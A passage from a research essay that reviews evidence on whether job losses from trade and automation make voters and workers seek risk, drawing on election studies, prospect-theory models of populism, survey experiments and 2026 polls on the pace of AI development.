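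The effect outlasted the recession by decades and remained after Shigeoka accounted for people's current circumstances, so it may be a change in risk preference and not just a response to being short of money. That would distinguish it from the German result, which faded within two years. But Shigeoka measured the state of the local job market, so some of the men in his study may never have lost a job or failed to find one.

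This finding may differ from the Korean evidence, in which frustrated young people gamble more, because the stakes were not the same. Shigeoka asked people to stake their monthly income, while cryptocurrency mostly attracts savings that people can afford to lose, or think they can. The same person might refuse to leave a secure employer and still put $2,000 into a volatile coin. After a setback, people seem readier to make side bets than to risk their main source of income. This would also fit the Americans' lottery tickets and the Germans' self-descriptions, although no study has measured both kinds of risk-taking in the same people before and after a job loss.

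A downturn in entry-level hiring, whatever its cause, might therefore leave a generation of graduates more careful about their careers, though this is an extrapolation from one study of Japanese men.

### Losses from trade and automation

None of these studies measures how attitudes to risk change after import competition or automation specifically. Hirshman and colleagues mention automation only in their closing remarks, as one cause of future job losses. Pandemic layoffs are weak evidence about displacement because many of the jobs returned within months. The German workplace closures are a closer match, and about a third of the 239 workers worked in production, but the interview question did not record why a workplace had closed.

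A worker whose whole occupation is shrinking could be more or less willing to gamble than others who lost work. She has less chance of getting back to her old income through an ordinary job, which might make a long shot look better. But she also has reason to expect further losses, which should make her more careful.

The German panel could help to settle this. It included the risk question in 2004, 2006 and every year from 2008, so researchers could compare the answers of workers in industries with high and low exposure to imports or industrial robots. Workplace closures alone would give them too few people, since ten years of interviews produced only 239. Measuring exposure by industry or region would add thousands more, including people who kept their jobs but had reason to fear losing them.

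## What elections after trade shocks and automation show

Researchers who measured exposure to imports and robots by industry and region found that harder-hit places moved toward nationalist and right-wing politicians, many of whom promised to overturn existing economic policy. It is much harder to tell whether their voters were gambling.

Most of these studies concern the China shock, the rapid growth of Chinese exports from the 1990s to about 2010 and the losses it caused in competing industries elsewhere. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, as Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) note in *Importing Political Polarization?*. The losses were concentrated in particular industries, and therefore in particular towns, so their effects on elections are easier to trace than those of a nationwide recession.

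### How researchers isolate the effect of imports

Suppose a town's furniture factory closes and its voters then shift toward a nationalist candidate. Chinese competition, bad management or falling demand for furniture may have closed the factory, and the last two could also have changed the town's imports and its voters' mood.

To get around this, researchers start from what each region made before imports surged. For every industry, they multiply its share of the region's jobs by the later growth in Chinese imports of its products, and then add up the results:

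exposure of a region = Σ (industry's share of the region's jobs) × (growth in Chinese imports in that industry)

A region that once had a tenth of its workers in textiles gets a high score whatever its own factories did afterward.

The import figures can still reflect problems at home, so researchers predict them using imports to another country. *Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2016) uses Chinese exports to the United States to predict Britain's imports from China. A badly run mill in Lancashire doesn't affect how many Chinese shirts Americans buy, whereas China's growing factories send more shirts to both countries. The part of Britain's import growth that the American figures predict is therefore probably due to China's growth. Economists call the American figures an instrument. Researchers who study automation similarly predict the spread of robots at home from their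 spread through the same industries in other countries.

The method can fail if something other than Chinese supply moved both countries' imports together. Old textile towns might have been drifting toward nationalists anyway, so researchers adjust for factors such as education and earlier votes. Because the method compares places, it can't show whether the people who changed their votes were the ones who had lost their jobs.

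### American districts

Autor and colleagues measured exposure to import competition in commuting zones, groups of counties that share a labor market, and matched the zones to congressional districts. In every congressional election from 2010 to 2016, districts with larger increases in import competition were more likely than before to elect a Republican. The gains went to conservative rather than moderate Republicans. More exposed counties also moved toward Republican presidential candidates between 2000 and 2016.

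Import competition changed the parties' seats more than their votes. It had little effect on the Republicans' overall share of the congressional vote, and in some years the effect was negative. But Republicans gained votes in close districts, while Democrats gained votes in safe ones.

Television habits and political donations changed too. Autor and colleagues compared places at the 75th percentile of exposure with places at the 25th. Between 2004 and 2012, Fox News's share of the cable news audience grew by about 5 percentage points more in the more exposed zones, though people there didn't watch more cable news overall. Between 2002 and 2010, donations from the most liberal third of donors grew about 35% more in the more exposed districts, and donations from the most conservative third grew about 23% more, although the conservative estimate was only marginally significant. There was no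 clear effect on donations from moderates.

Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Both became less likely to elect a moderate Democrat. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of false positives, and they call their overall evidence strong but not definitive.

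Moderates' losses after trade shocks don't necessarily show that voters wanted more risk, because a politician can be extreme and still be predictable. Electing a conservative who has voted the same way for 20 years is much less of a gamble than electing an untested outsider. Autor and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the losses. Imports cut local tax revenue and pushed more people onto public benefits, so groups competed harder for government money and each backed the politicians it saw as its champions.

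### Brexit and Western Europe

Leaving the European Union was closer to a real gamble, since no member state had left before and nobody knew what Britain's trade terms would be afterward. In the June 2016 referendum, 51.9% of voters chose Leave.

Colantone and Stanig measured each British region's exposure to Chinese imports, using its industries at the end of the 1980s and the growth in those imports between 1990 and 2007. Leave's vote share was about 2 percentage points higher in a region one standard deviation more exposed than another, which is roughly the gap between an average region and one in the top sixth. Leave's national share exceeded 50% by about the same amount, but comparing regions can't show whether Britain would have voted Remain without the growth in Chinese imports.

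The number of immigrants in a region didn't explain the result. If anything, places with more immigrants tended to vote Remain. In Colantone and Stanig (2018), the published version of the study, immigrants from countries that had recently joined the EU were the exception.

Colantone and Stanig also used a survey of individual voters, and the results don't fit the personal-loss explanation well. Service workers, whose jobs don't compete with Chinese factories, responded to their region's import shock about as much as anyone else. Only retired people didn't respond. Colantone and Stanig conclude that people were reacting more to the state of their local economy than to their own finances. Prospect theory, however, is about a person's own losses. A hairdresser in a former mill town may well have lost customers or seen her house fall in value, but she may also have kept all her income and voted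 Leave because of what had happened to the town.

The two researchers found a similar pattern in Western Europe, where regions hit harder by Chinese imports moved toward nationalist and radical-right parties. Autor and colleagues report that other studies found more far-right votes in French and German regions exposed to trade with low-wage countries.

### Robots

Research on robots has found a similar pattern. Frey, Berger and Chen found that Donald Trump won more support in 2016 in American areas where industrial robots had spread further. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that robots raised support for the radical right in Western Europe.

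Automation makes it especially hard to identify who is exposed, because a man who lost his welding job to a robot may now drive a van, and a survey will record him as a driver. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig therefore estimated what work someone of his age, sex and education would probably have done in his region before the robots came, and measured how far robots later spread through that kind of work. This measure comes closer to displacement than a regional average, but it is still an estimate of what probably happened to people like him.

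In a 2020 study, Erica Owen found that people in routine jobs that machines could do were more protectionist and more likely to support right-wing parties, according to Bisbee and Rosendorff (2021) in *Anti-Globalization Sentiment*. These people still had their jobs, so Owen's result is about exposure to automation, and perhaps fear of it.

### A model of voters who want a risky candidate

In 1988 the psychologists Quattrone and Tversky suggested that hard times could lead voters to take political risks, which would help little-known challengers and hurt incumbents. *Economic Shocks and Populism* (Panunzi, Pavoni and Tabellini, 2024) turned this idea into a formal model and offers the clearest argument for seeing populist votes as gambles.

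The model has two candidates. The moderate leaves each voter with a known income θ. The populist gives the voter θ − z + η, where z is a cost, because the populist is assumed to manage the economy less well, and η is a random amount that averages zero. Ordinary cautious voters would never choose the populist, who offers less money on average and more uncertainty. But voters in the model value income c by

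c + μ(c − x)

where x is the reference point. The function μ is zero for anyone at or above x. Below x it is a penalty, and it grows more slowly the further the voter falls.

For example, let μ(d) = 2d + d²/80 for losses, in thousands of dollars, which is one of many curves that fit the model's assumptions. Suppose everyone's reference point is $60,000, and electing the populist would lower each voter's income by $1,000 on average, with equal odds of ending up $20,000 above or below that average. No real government moves incomes that much, but this is the same gamble the displaced worker faced when a new company offered her a job.

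| Income under the moderate | Score for the moderate | Score for the populist |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100 | 99 |
| $60,000 | 60 | 40.8 |
| $50,000 | 31.3 | 24.0 |
| $40,000 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The worker whose income has fallen to $40,000 votes for the populist. Someone who has lost $10,000 votes firmly against, because a further fall would hurt a lot and she could win back at most $10,000. The strongest opponent is the person whose income is exactly what he expected. The rich voter could lose $20,000 without falling below $60,000, so he objects only to the $1,000.

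In the model, large economic losses make people more willing to vote for risk, while small losses make them less willing. A region where many people have lost a little should therefore become more cautious.

It also depends on an assumption that Panunzi and colleagues admit is unusual. They assume that a voter's appetite for risk grows, or at least does not shrink, as the voter falls further below the reference point. The curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their students' choices bends most sharply just below the reference point and straightens further down. Deeply disappointed voters on that curve would still like risk, but less and less as things got worse.

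### From income loss to populist votes in Germany

Panunzi and colleagues tested the model with data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, the yearly survey in which Hetschko and Preuss found that workers became more cautious when their workplaces closed. Panunzi's team looked for evidence that income losses make people dissatisfied, that this dissatisfaction makes them seek risk, and that seeking risk draws them to populists.

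The study used answers from 2008 to 2016. A large loss meant an income at least 26% below the person's average over the previous three years. "Very dissatisfied" meant a score of 3 or lower on an 11-point scale of satisfaction with household income, and "very willing to take risks" meant a 9 or 10 out of 10. The populist parties were the Alternative for Germany, the Pirate Party and a group of far-right parties. The 2020 working paper version gives the size of each link.

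| Link | Comparing everyone | Following the same people |
|---|---|---|
| After a large income loss, being very dissatisfied | +1.3 points | Positive, barely significant |
| When very dissatisfied, being very willing to take risks | +2.6 points | +4.9 points |
| When very willing to take risks, leaning to a populist party | +0.6 points | +7.4 points |
| After a large income loss, leaning to a populist party | +0.2 points | +0.2 points |

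The right-hand column is the better test in principle, because a person's upbringing and character stay the same from year to year. But its numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The method can use only people whose answer changed during the survey, and only about 1% of all responses leaned populist. That left about 7,300 of nearly 194,000 responses, from the few people who started or stopped leaning populist.

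Every link has the sign the model predicts, but the chain starts weakly. A large income loss raised the chance of leaning populist by 0.2 points, an estimate significant only at the 10% level. The people in the survey who most resemble displaced workers are those who became unemployed. Unemployment made them much less satisfied with their income, but once Panunzi and colleagues accounted for income, it did not make them detectably more willing to take extreme risks or more likely to lean populist.

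Attitudes to risk also explain little of the connection between disappointment and populism. Accounting for them weakened the link by about 6% when comparing everyone and by about 11% when following the same people. These figures are rough because they rely on a single question about risk, and a better measure might have explained more. Still, most of what draws very dissatisfied Germans to populist parties seems to be something else. Panunzi and colleagues say that they can't estimate causal effects and that dissatisfaction probably affects politics directly.

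Hetschko and Preuss found that workers became more cautious after a closure, while Panunzi and colleagues found in the same survey that dissatisfied people became bolder. The first study looked at the average rating, and the second looked at who gave the top two answers. Both could be right if hardship makes most people careful and a few reckless, as the survey of French and British adults suggested. But a few reckless voters seldom decide an election unless it is as close as the Brexit referendum.

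### Are populist governments really a gamble?

The model assumes that populists in office bring lower incomes and more uncertainty. Panunzi, Pavoni and Tabellini (2026), in *The Political Implications of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, tested this on 27 periods of populist government in 18 countries, several of them in Latin America. For each period, they compared the country's economy after the populist took power with a weighted mix of other countries' economies that had followed the same path until then.

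Populist rule lowered income per person by about 9.2% on average. It also made growth more volatile, raising its standard deviation by 0.72 percentage points, or about 20%. Populists often come to power after a crisis. Comparing each country with a mix of other countries should allow for that, provided that the mix would have recovered the way the real country would have without populist rule.

Voting for a populist is a bad bet. If growth varies independently from year to year, a country's chance of being at least 20% richer after 15 years than it would normally expect is about 8% under an ordinary government and 4% under a populist one. Growth is more volatile under populists, but this makes only gains above about 45% more likely. This rough calculation uses national averages, and one worker's income can vary far more than her country's. Still, for the bet to make sense, even a voter who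 badly wanted to win back a lost income would have to be hoping for a very unlikely gain, or believe the odds were better than they have been.

Voters act on the odds they perceive. The evidence from 27 governments shows that populists turned out to be risky, but not that their voters saw them as risky when they voted. Someone who believes a politician's promise to bring the factories back may not feel she is gambling.

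The 2026 paper also lets the candidates compete over taxes, which explains why populist coalitions can include both rich and very disappointed voters. In the example above, a payment that raised the displaced worker's income from $40,000 to $55,000 would send her back to the moderate. Because redistribution makes voters less disappointed, it draws them away from the risky candidate, who then has less reason to promise it. By offering low taxes instead, the candidate can win over the rich and still keep many of the very disappointed.

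European survey data fit this fairly well. People in economic difficulty were about 10% more likely than others to vote for a right-wing populist party, and people in the top fifth of incomes were about 11% more likely than those in the middle fifth. Left-wing populists drew on the poor and the struggling, but Panunzi and colleagues say their theory doesn't apply to left-wing populists. This exception is awkward because left-wing populists are often just as untested. If disappointed voters wanted risk for its own sake, the theory should cover both.

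### Populism as the choice of cautious people

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi think populist voters are more averse to risk than other people. In *Inequality Aversion, Populism, and the Backlash Against Globalization*, Pástor and Veronesi give each person the utility

C^(1−γ)/(1−γ) − ηV

where C is the person's consumption, γ is how strongly they dislike risk, V is inequality within their country and η is how much inequality bothers them.

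In this model, bold people take jobs and investments that depend on global growth, while cautious people choose safer ones. As the world economy grows, the bold get richer and inequality rises. Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, but inequality keeps bothering them. Eventually a majority would give up some income for less inequality, so they vote to close the borders. Cautious people are the most willing to do so, because they gained less from globalization and lose less when it ends.

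The two models disagree about when a backlash should come. Panunzi and colleagues predict it after a large shock that leaves many people worse off than they expected. Pástor and Veronesi predict it after a long period of growth, and they point out that Trump's election and the Brexit vote both came after seven years of growth. In their model, most forms of redistribution can only delay the backlash. The disagreement is partly about whether a vote for a populist is a gamble, as in Panunzi and colleagues' model, or a choice of a smaller, more equal economy whose effects voters can foresee, as in Pástor and Veronesi's.

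The British Election Study, a large survey that tracked voters before and after the referendum, can be used to test explanations of the Brexit vote. Pástor and Veronesi report that people with less income and less education were more likely to support Brexit. They count this as support for their model, since both groups tend to be more cautious. But almost every theory of the Brexit vote predicts the same pattern, so it doesn't help distinguish between them.

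The survey also asked people directly how willing they were to take risks, on a four-point scale. Each step towards greater willingness was associated with about 12% higher odds of supporting Brexit, or about 22% higher after allowing for income, education, age, politics and attitudes to elites. For someone who otherwise had a 50% chance of supporting Brexit, the larger figure means a 55% chance.

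Pástor and Veronesi accept that this looks inconsistent with their model and give several reasons not to put much weight on it. A cautious person who is well insured may say she is happy to take risks. People who take risks with money can be cautious about their health. The effects of leaving the EU were uncertain, unlike those of closing the borders in their model, so risk-takers may have liked Brexit for reasons the model leaves out. This last reason amounts to conceding that Brexit was partly a gamble and that gamblers were drawn to it.

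Still, willingness to take risks explains only about 0.2% of the variation in support for Brexit, compared with 2% for income and 9% for education. The correlation also shows only that bolder people were more likely to favor Leave, and they may have been bold all their lives. To support the idea that economic loss creates political gamblers, researchers would have to find people who became more willing to take risks after a loss and then moved toward Leave. The British study interviewed many of the same people repeatedly, so researchers could check for this.

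### Protection, status and culture

A worker who fears for her job might vote for tariffs out of caution. Open trade is the gamble for her because it exposes her to foreign competition that she can't predict or insure against, and a politician's promise to limit imports is something like insurance.

Bisbee and Rosendorff's findings support this reading. They rated Americans' jobs as less secure when fewer jobs with similar tasks existed in the same state, so a welder surrounded by employers who need welders counted as fairly secure. When imports hit people's industry, support for NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, fell by about 3 points on average and by about 10 points among the insecure. Bisbee and Rosendorff describe the insecure as losers from globalization "who have not yet lost." Because they have not been displaced, prospect theory does not predict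 that they would gamble yet.

Congress responded in much the same way. Autor and colleagues cite research by Feigenbaum and Hall, which found that representatives from districts hit by imports voted for more protectionist trade bills. The effect was the same size in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive ones. This suggests that voters in exposed places wanted protection whichever party they supported, and that politicians knew it.

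Voting for protection and voting for a gamble are hard to tell apart when a politician promises to bring back the past. If a steelworker's reference point is the wage he earned in 1995, a candidate who says that tariffs will reopen the mill is offering to restore it. He is seeking protection if he thinks the plan will probably work, and gambling if he thinks it will probably fail but votes for it anyway. His ballot is the same either way, and none of these studies asked voters how likely they thought the promises were to come true.

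Other voters may care less about their income than about their standing. Panunzi and colleagues note that people who fear losing social status are more likely to support populists. Economists have built models in which a trade shock changes which group people feel they belong to. In these models, a factory worker who thought of himself as working-class and wanted higher taxes on the rich may start to see himself as part of a nation under threat, and want tariffs and less immigration instead. Autor and colleagues can't separate this explanation from competition for public money, but they note that a change in group identity predicts the rise in support for protection, which competition for public money doesn't directly explain. They suspect that politicians strengthen the shift by exploiting it.

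The British evidence fits this account in one respect. Concern about immigration strongly predicted a Leave vote, and once Colantone and Stanig controlled for it, the import shock did little more to predict the vote. But people were more concerned about immigration where imports had hit harder, and their concern had no clear relation to how many immigrants lived nearby. They may have blamed immigrants for damage that trade had done.

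*Not so far east* confirms that Chinese imports affected the Brexit vote and finds a larger effect for imports from Central and Eastern Europe, whose workers had been free to move to Britain since the region joined the EU. If people voted Leave only because they had lost money and wanted to gamble, it shouldn't matter where the imports came from. The larger effect makes sense if voters were partly responding to who they thought was responsible, since leaving the EU would have changed the rules on trade and migration with countries such as Poland.

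Economic losses of any kind probably explain only part of the populist vote. The share was about a third in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, discussed in the blog post *Does economic hardship really explain populism?* Within that third, cuts to public spending and people's own sense of hardship mattered more than import shocks, which makes it harder to predict votes from exposure to import shocks alone. The finding fits somewhat better with the account of Panunzi and colleagues, in which voters respond to disappointment. They warn that imposing austerity on a country in distress could push its voters toward political risks.

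### Votes against a source of change

Whatever the voters' motives, places that had lost out to trade moved toward politicians and causes that promised less of it. Trade brings changes that nobody in the affected town controls, such as new competitors, falling prices and whole industries moving abroad. Voters who simply wanted more variance could have asked for more openness instead, hoping that their town would land the next export boom.

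At most, then, the gambling theory is right that some people accepted a risky means to a safer end. Being willing to take risks to reach a goal doesn't imply wanting the goal itself to be risky. Leaving the EU had uncertain consequences, but some of the people who voted for it seem to have wanted a more familiar country.

In Owen's study, workers with the most automatable jobs wanted protection from foreign goods, though this would not stop their employers from buying robots. They may have misjudged the threat, or they may have chosen among the policies on offer, since many politicians were promising tariffs and hardly any were promising to limit automation.

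## What workers say when asked about slowing technology

Politicians rarely offer voters the option of slowing automation, but since 2018 several research teams have surveyed people on whether governments should slow or limit new technology at work. The teams randomly varied what respondents read beforehand. Respondents seldom had to give anything up, so their answers may not show what they would support if it required a sacrifice.

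### Who wants a slowdown

For *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Gallego, Kuo and colleagues surveyed 3,100 members of Spain's workforce in late 2018. When asked how technology would affect their own job prospects over the next five years, 53% expected good effects and 19% bad ones. The survey also asked whether the government should speed up or slow down the adoption of new technology at work. Among people who answered without any prompting, 66% wanted it faster and fewer than 5% wanted it slower.

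Support for slowing technology was 28 points higher among the most worried workers than among the most optimistic, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale had only five answers, 25 points apart, so the gap is about one answer, such as from "somewhat accelerate" to "neither." Since so few people asked for a slowdown, many of the worried workers probably wanted neither a speedup nor a slowdown.

The same worry didn't make people want higher unemployment benefits or more social spending. Gallego and colleagues suggest that workers would rather keep their jobs than receive money for losing them. Many people in routine jobs also earn middle incomes, and may expect to pay more for redistribution than they receive from it. The wording may also have mattered, because both questions about compensation mentioned higher taxes, while the question about slowing technology mentioned no cost.

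To test whether worry makes people want to slow technology, the researchers had a third of the sample think about technology at work just before the policy questions. Only this group had reported how worried it was, so the researchers trained an algorithm on its answers to predict who else would be worried. The prompt raised support for slowing technology among people with high predicted worry and had no effect on the optimists. It didn't raise support for redistribution in either group. The survey took place four years before ChatGPT was released, so Spanish workers' enthusiasm for "new technologies" may not extend to today's AI.

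### What speeches and news stories change

By late 2024 the mood was gloomier. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and most of them read a statement by a fictional politician. An optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. A pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version called the future uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers.

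In the group that read no statement, 66% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows the difference from this group in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

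The petitions were real ones on Change.org, and each matched one of the statements. About 43% of the sample said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one, which wanted the government simply to promote AI. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

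Respondents also rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Battiston and colleagues found that the statements had similar effects on bold and cautious people. If backing AI felt like a bet, the optimistic statement might have had a larger effect on bold people. However, it described gains for the economy as a whole, so they may have seen nothing in it to bet on.

Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, tested whether people respond differently to a layoff when machines are the cause. In an experiment with 2,977 Americans, some read a news story about a food company laying off a fifth of its workers, with no reason given. Others read the same story with the explanation that machines would do the work. The explanation didn't change support for helping the workers, for taxing and regulating firms, or for tariffs and immigration limits. Support for retraining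 and financial help was already close to 75% without the explanation, which left little room for an increase. Among people given no reason, 36% thought firms were justified in replacing workers with robots, and the explanation raised that share by about 4 points.

Ladreit also looked separately at people who said they had lost a job to robots or foreign competition. When the story gave no cause, they were more likely than others to support tariffs and immigration limits. When the story gave machines as the cause, that difference disappeared. Ladreit concludes that some of the hostility to trade and immigration after automation comes from people misunderstanding what caused the job losses. These respondents also seem to have been choosing a remedy to fit the cause more than seeking upheaval, though the result relies on their own accounts of why they lost their jobs.

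Reassuring people doesn't reliably change the policies they want either. For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2022), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 Americans and Germans in early 2019 and told some of them about research that found robots had caused no net loss of jobs. Concern about rising unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations, mostly because pessimists about technology became less worried, but the pessimists' policy views stayed the same. Optimists wanted less government intervention, and people with neutral views leaned weakly toward more.

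### News about one's own job

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) asked 4,284 American workers and jobseekers in spring 2022 how likely it was that automation would cost them a job, or keep them from finding one, within ten years. The average answer was 35%. They then told about half of the sample the average answer from people in similar occupations in an earlier survey. Some heard that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford, and others that it came from people like them. The figure measured only other workers' fears, but it was often far from what the respondent had guessed.

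Good news changed people's answers little, but those who heard a figure at least 50 points above their own guess wanted an average income tax 4 points higher and a much larger basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They also rated themselves 9 points more likely to join a union. They were no more likely to plan on retraining or changing occupation, and they moved slightly to the left without becoming measurably more populist.

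In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, bad news like this already counts as a loss. If such a loss made people gamble, some of these workers might have planned to leave their occupation for something new, but they asked for insurance instead. However, a number on a screen is a very mild loss, and Golin and Rauh didn't ask how fast technology should advance.

Their finding on redistribution conflicts with the Spanish one, perhaps because the news given to the Americans was personal. That can't be the whole explanation, because a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, which Battiston and colleagues describe, was also personal. Workers watched a language model perform the most common core task of their own occupation. This changed their support for restrictions such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies define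 redistribution, since Golin and Rauh include a tax on robots' income.

Using AI affects people differently from reading about its dangers. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) report an online experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults. Those who tried generative AI felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, yet they gave more support to progressive social policy. Fear for their own jobs can't explain that added support, but they may have been thinking about how the software would affect other people or who should share in the gains.

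### The price of avoiding automation

The most direct measure of how much people dislike the risk of automation comes from a Swiss survey reported in *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?* (Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2024). In autumn 2023, the researchers asked 5,952 residents to imagine having a 40-year-old son or daughter and to choose between two careers for that child. Each person made seven choices. The careers differed in pay, education, rank and the chance (30%, 45% or 60%) that machines would completely take over the occupation within ten years. Using an imagined child let the researchers give everyone the same options, whatever their own age or job.

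The choices implied that people would give up about 16,400 Swiss francs a year, or 19% of the median salary, to lower the risk by 10 points. A second statistical model, which allowed preferences to vary, gave an estimate of about 17%. A top management position was worth only about 1,500 francs a year to them.

By a rough calculation, the Swiss were willing to lose money on average to avoid the added risk. Suppose the child works until 65, machines take over halfway through the ten years if they take over at all, and a replaced worker earns half as much from then on. A career with a 40% risk would then have to pay about 5% more than one with a 30% risk to match its expected lifetime earnings, or about 12% more if replaced workers never earned anything again. The Swiss wanted about 19% more. They may have been counting losses other than pay, such as status, and answers about an imaginary child's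 salary can exaggerate what people would really give up.

Attitudes to risk made little difference. People who described themselves as risk-seeking wanted about 1,000 francs (roughly 6%) less than others, and only a handful seemed to prefer the riskier career. Respondents over 50 wanted about 2,100 francs more than those under 35. Cattaneo and colleagues suspect that some older people had been unemployed after earlier changes in technology. If so, that experience had made them more careful, but the study didn't compare people who had lost work with people who hadn't.

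### Exposure and felt threat

Election studies usually measure workers' exposure to automation, which is only loosely related to whether they feel threatened. Gallego and colleagues measured both. They based one exposure score on how often a job involved ten tasks that machines were unlikely to take over. On a scale from 0 to 1, workers who wanted technology slowed averaged 0.62 on this score, compared with 0.57 for other workers. The two groups' average worry differed far more, at 0.63 compared with 0.36. Once the researchers accounted for worry, exposure no longer predicted who wanted a slowdown.

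Even the most exposed workers were seldom very worried. Between the least exposed fifth of workers and the most exposed fifth, the chance of being very optimistic fell from 24% to 10%, but the chance of being very worried rose only from 2% to 5%. The standard measure of exposure in this research, which scores an occupation by how routine it is, didn't predict worry after the researchers allowed for income, job type and employment status.

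One reason is that how people use technology in an occupation can differ from what it could do there. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that the scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in how much American workers use generative AI. Older and newer scores can also differ. Older measures rated freelance writing fairly safe because it isn't routine, but newer ones put it among the most exposed occupations.

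Some workers who aren't usually expected to lose from automation also fear it. In Golin and Rauh's survey, workers under 40 in the top tenth of earners put their chance of losing a job to automation at nearly 50%, while older workers with similar pay put it below 30%. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing a job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they use it at work. Only about 3% of workers in Dixon's survey said they had already lost a job this way.

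More than half of the people in Arntz and colleagues' survey expected digital technology to raise unemployment, but only about a quarter were concerned about losing their own jobs. Ladreit's automation story made people more worried about American jobs in general but no more worried about their own. In both countries that Arntz and colleagues studied, people's type of job predicted how much they worried about their own prospects, but not how much they worried about the economy. In the United States, political views predicted both kinds of worry.

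A claim about "displaced voters" can therefore easily describe people who haven't been displaced. Many workers in exposed occupations don't feel threatened, and some people who do are well-paid 30-year-olds who have lost nothing. Few of these studies identify people who have lost work to automation, the group that the gambling theory is mainly about. Voters in an exposed region who choose a risky candidate may not have been thinking about technology.

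Technology could still affect workers who are unaware of its role. Gallego and colleagues point out that a worker may notice employers valuing her skills less without knowing why. She could then feel the loss, compare her situation with what it used to be and vote for a long shot. But if she doesn't connect the loss with technology, it gives her no particular reason to want AI to develop faster or slower.

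### Whether anyone was offered a gamble

A fair test of whether people will gamble on technology has to include a high-variance option that could benefit them personally. Most of these experiments described only harms, or gains for other people.

Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States about a firm's decision to introduce labor-saving technology. Some read only about lost jobs and lower wages. Others read in general terms that the technology would create jobs as well as eliminate them and might lower prices, and the rest saw tables with numbers. Learning about benefits made people think the decision was fairer but didn't change their views on policy. Price cuts of 20% or 50% had the largest effect on how fair they thought it was.

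These gains went to customers and skilled workers. In the research plan, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues' *Automation and AI Research Project*, low-skilled workers always lost both jobs and pay. They started with 200,000 jobs paying $50,000, and the technology left either 150,000 or 50,000 jobs, at $40,000 or $30,000. A respondent who identified with them could gain only a cheaper phone. The numbers were also presented as certain, so accepting them was a trade-off rather than a gamble.

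| Study | What people judged or chose | Possible gain for the respondent | Odds given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego and colleagues | Faster or slower technology at work | Left to the imagination | None |
| Battiston and colleagues | Policies and petitions on AI | Growth and new jobs in general | None |
| Golin and Rauh | Taxes, benefits, unions, retraining | Protection if the job goes | Chance of job loss |
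| Ladreit | Responses to other people's layoffs | None | None |
| Cattaneo and colleagues | A career for an imagined child | Higher pay for the child | Chance of replacement |
| Magistro and colleagues | Whether a firm's decision was fair | Lower prices | None, outcomes certain |

The Swiss study comes closest, because accepting more risk brought more pay. But the extra pay was modest and fixed, and the only uncertain outcome was a loss. This is more like extra pay for dangerous work than a bet that could restore a worker's former income.

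*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) reports a survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. In an experiment within the survey, the prospect of financial incentives improved people's opinion of automation. That fits the calculation that people should accept risk from AI only if they expect a share of its gains. The experiment doesn't show that people who have lost work respond more strongly than others.

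Researchers could test whether loss makes people gamble on technology by asking them to choose between slow development, which would leave their income unchanged, and fast development, which would bring an even chance of raising or cutting it by 40%. Some respondents would read that they would share in the gains, and others that the gains would go to other people. Another version could add a small chance of catastrophe. The main comparison would be between people who recently lost work to automation and people with the same income who never did. If loss makes people gamble on technology, the first group should choose fast development more often, and the difference should shrink when the gains go to others.

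Researchers would have to seek out displaced workers for this. By Dixon's figure, a survey the size of the Spanish one would include only about 90 people who had lost a job to AI, or 45 for each of two versions of the question.

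## What polls show about AI by income, occupation and job worry

In American polls from 2026, economically insecure people were mostly less keen on AI than everyone else, whereas they should have been keener if insecurity made people want to gamble on it. Pollsters have asked thousands of people whether AI is moving too fast, and some have broken down the results by income, type of work or worry about jobs. Like the survey experiments, though, these polls reach very few people who have lost work to AI.

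### Whether AI is moving too fast

In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* on May 9–11, 2026, 71% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar result from AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow.

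In the YouGov poll, 25% of Americans were very worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depend on. At least nine in ten of them thought the pace of AI was right or too fast. So few people found it too slow that, even if all of them were very worried, they would make up only about 8% of the very worried group, or 10% allowing for rounding.

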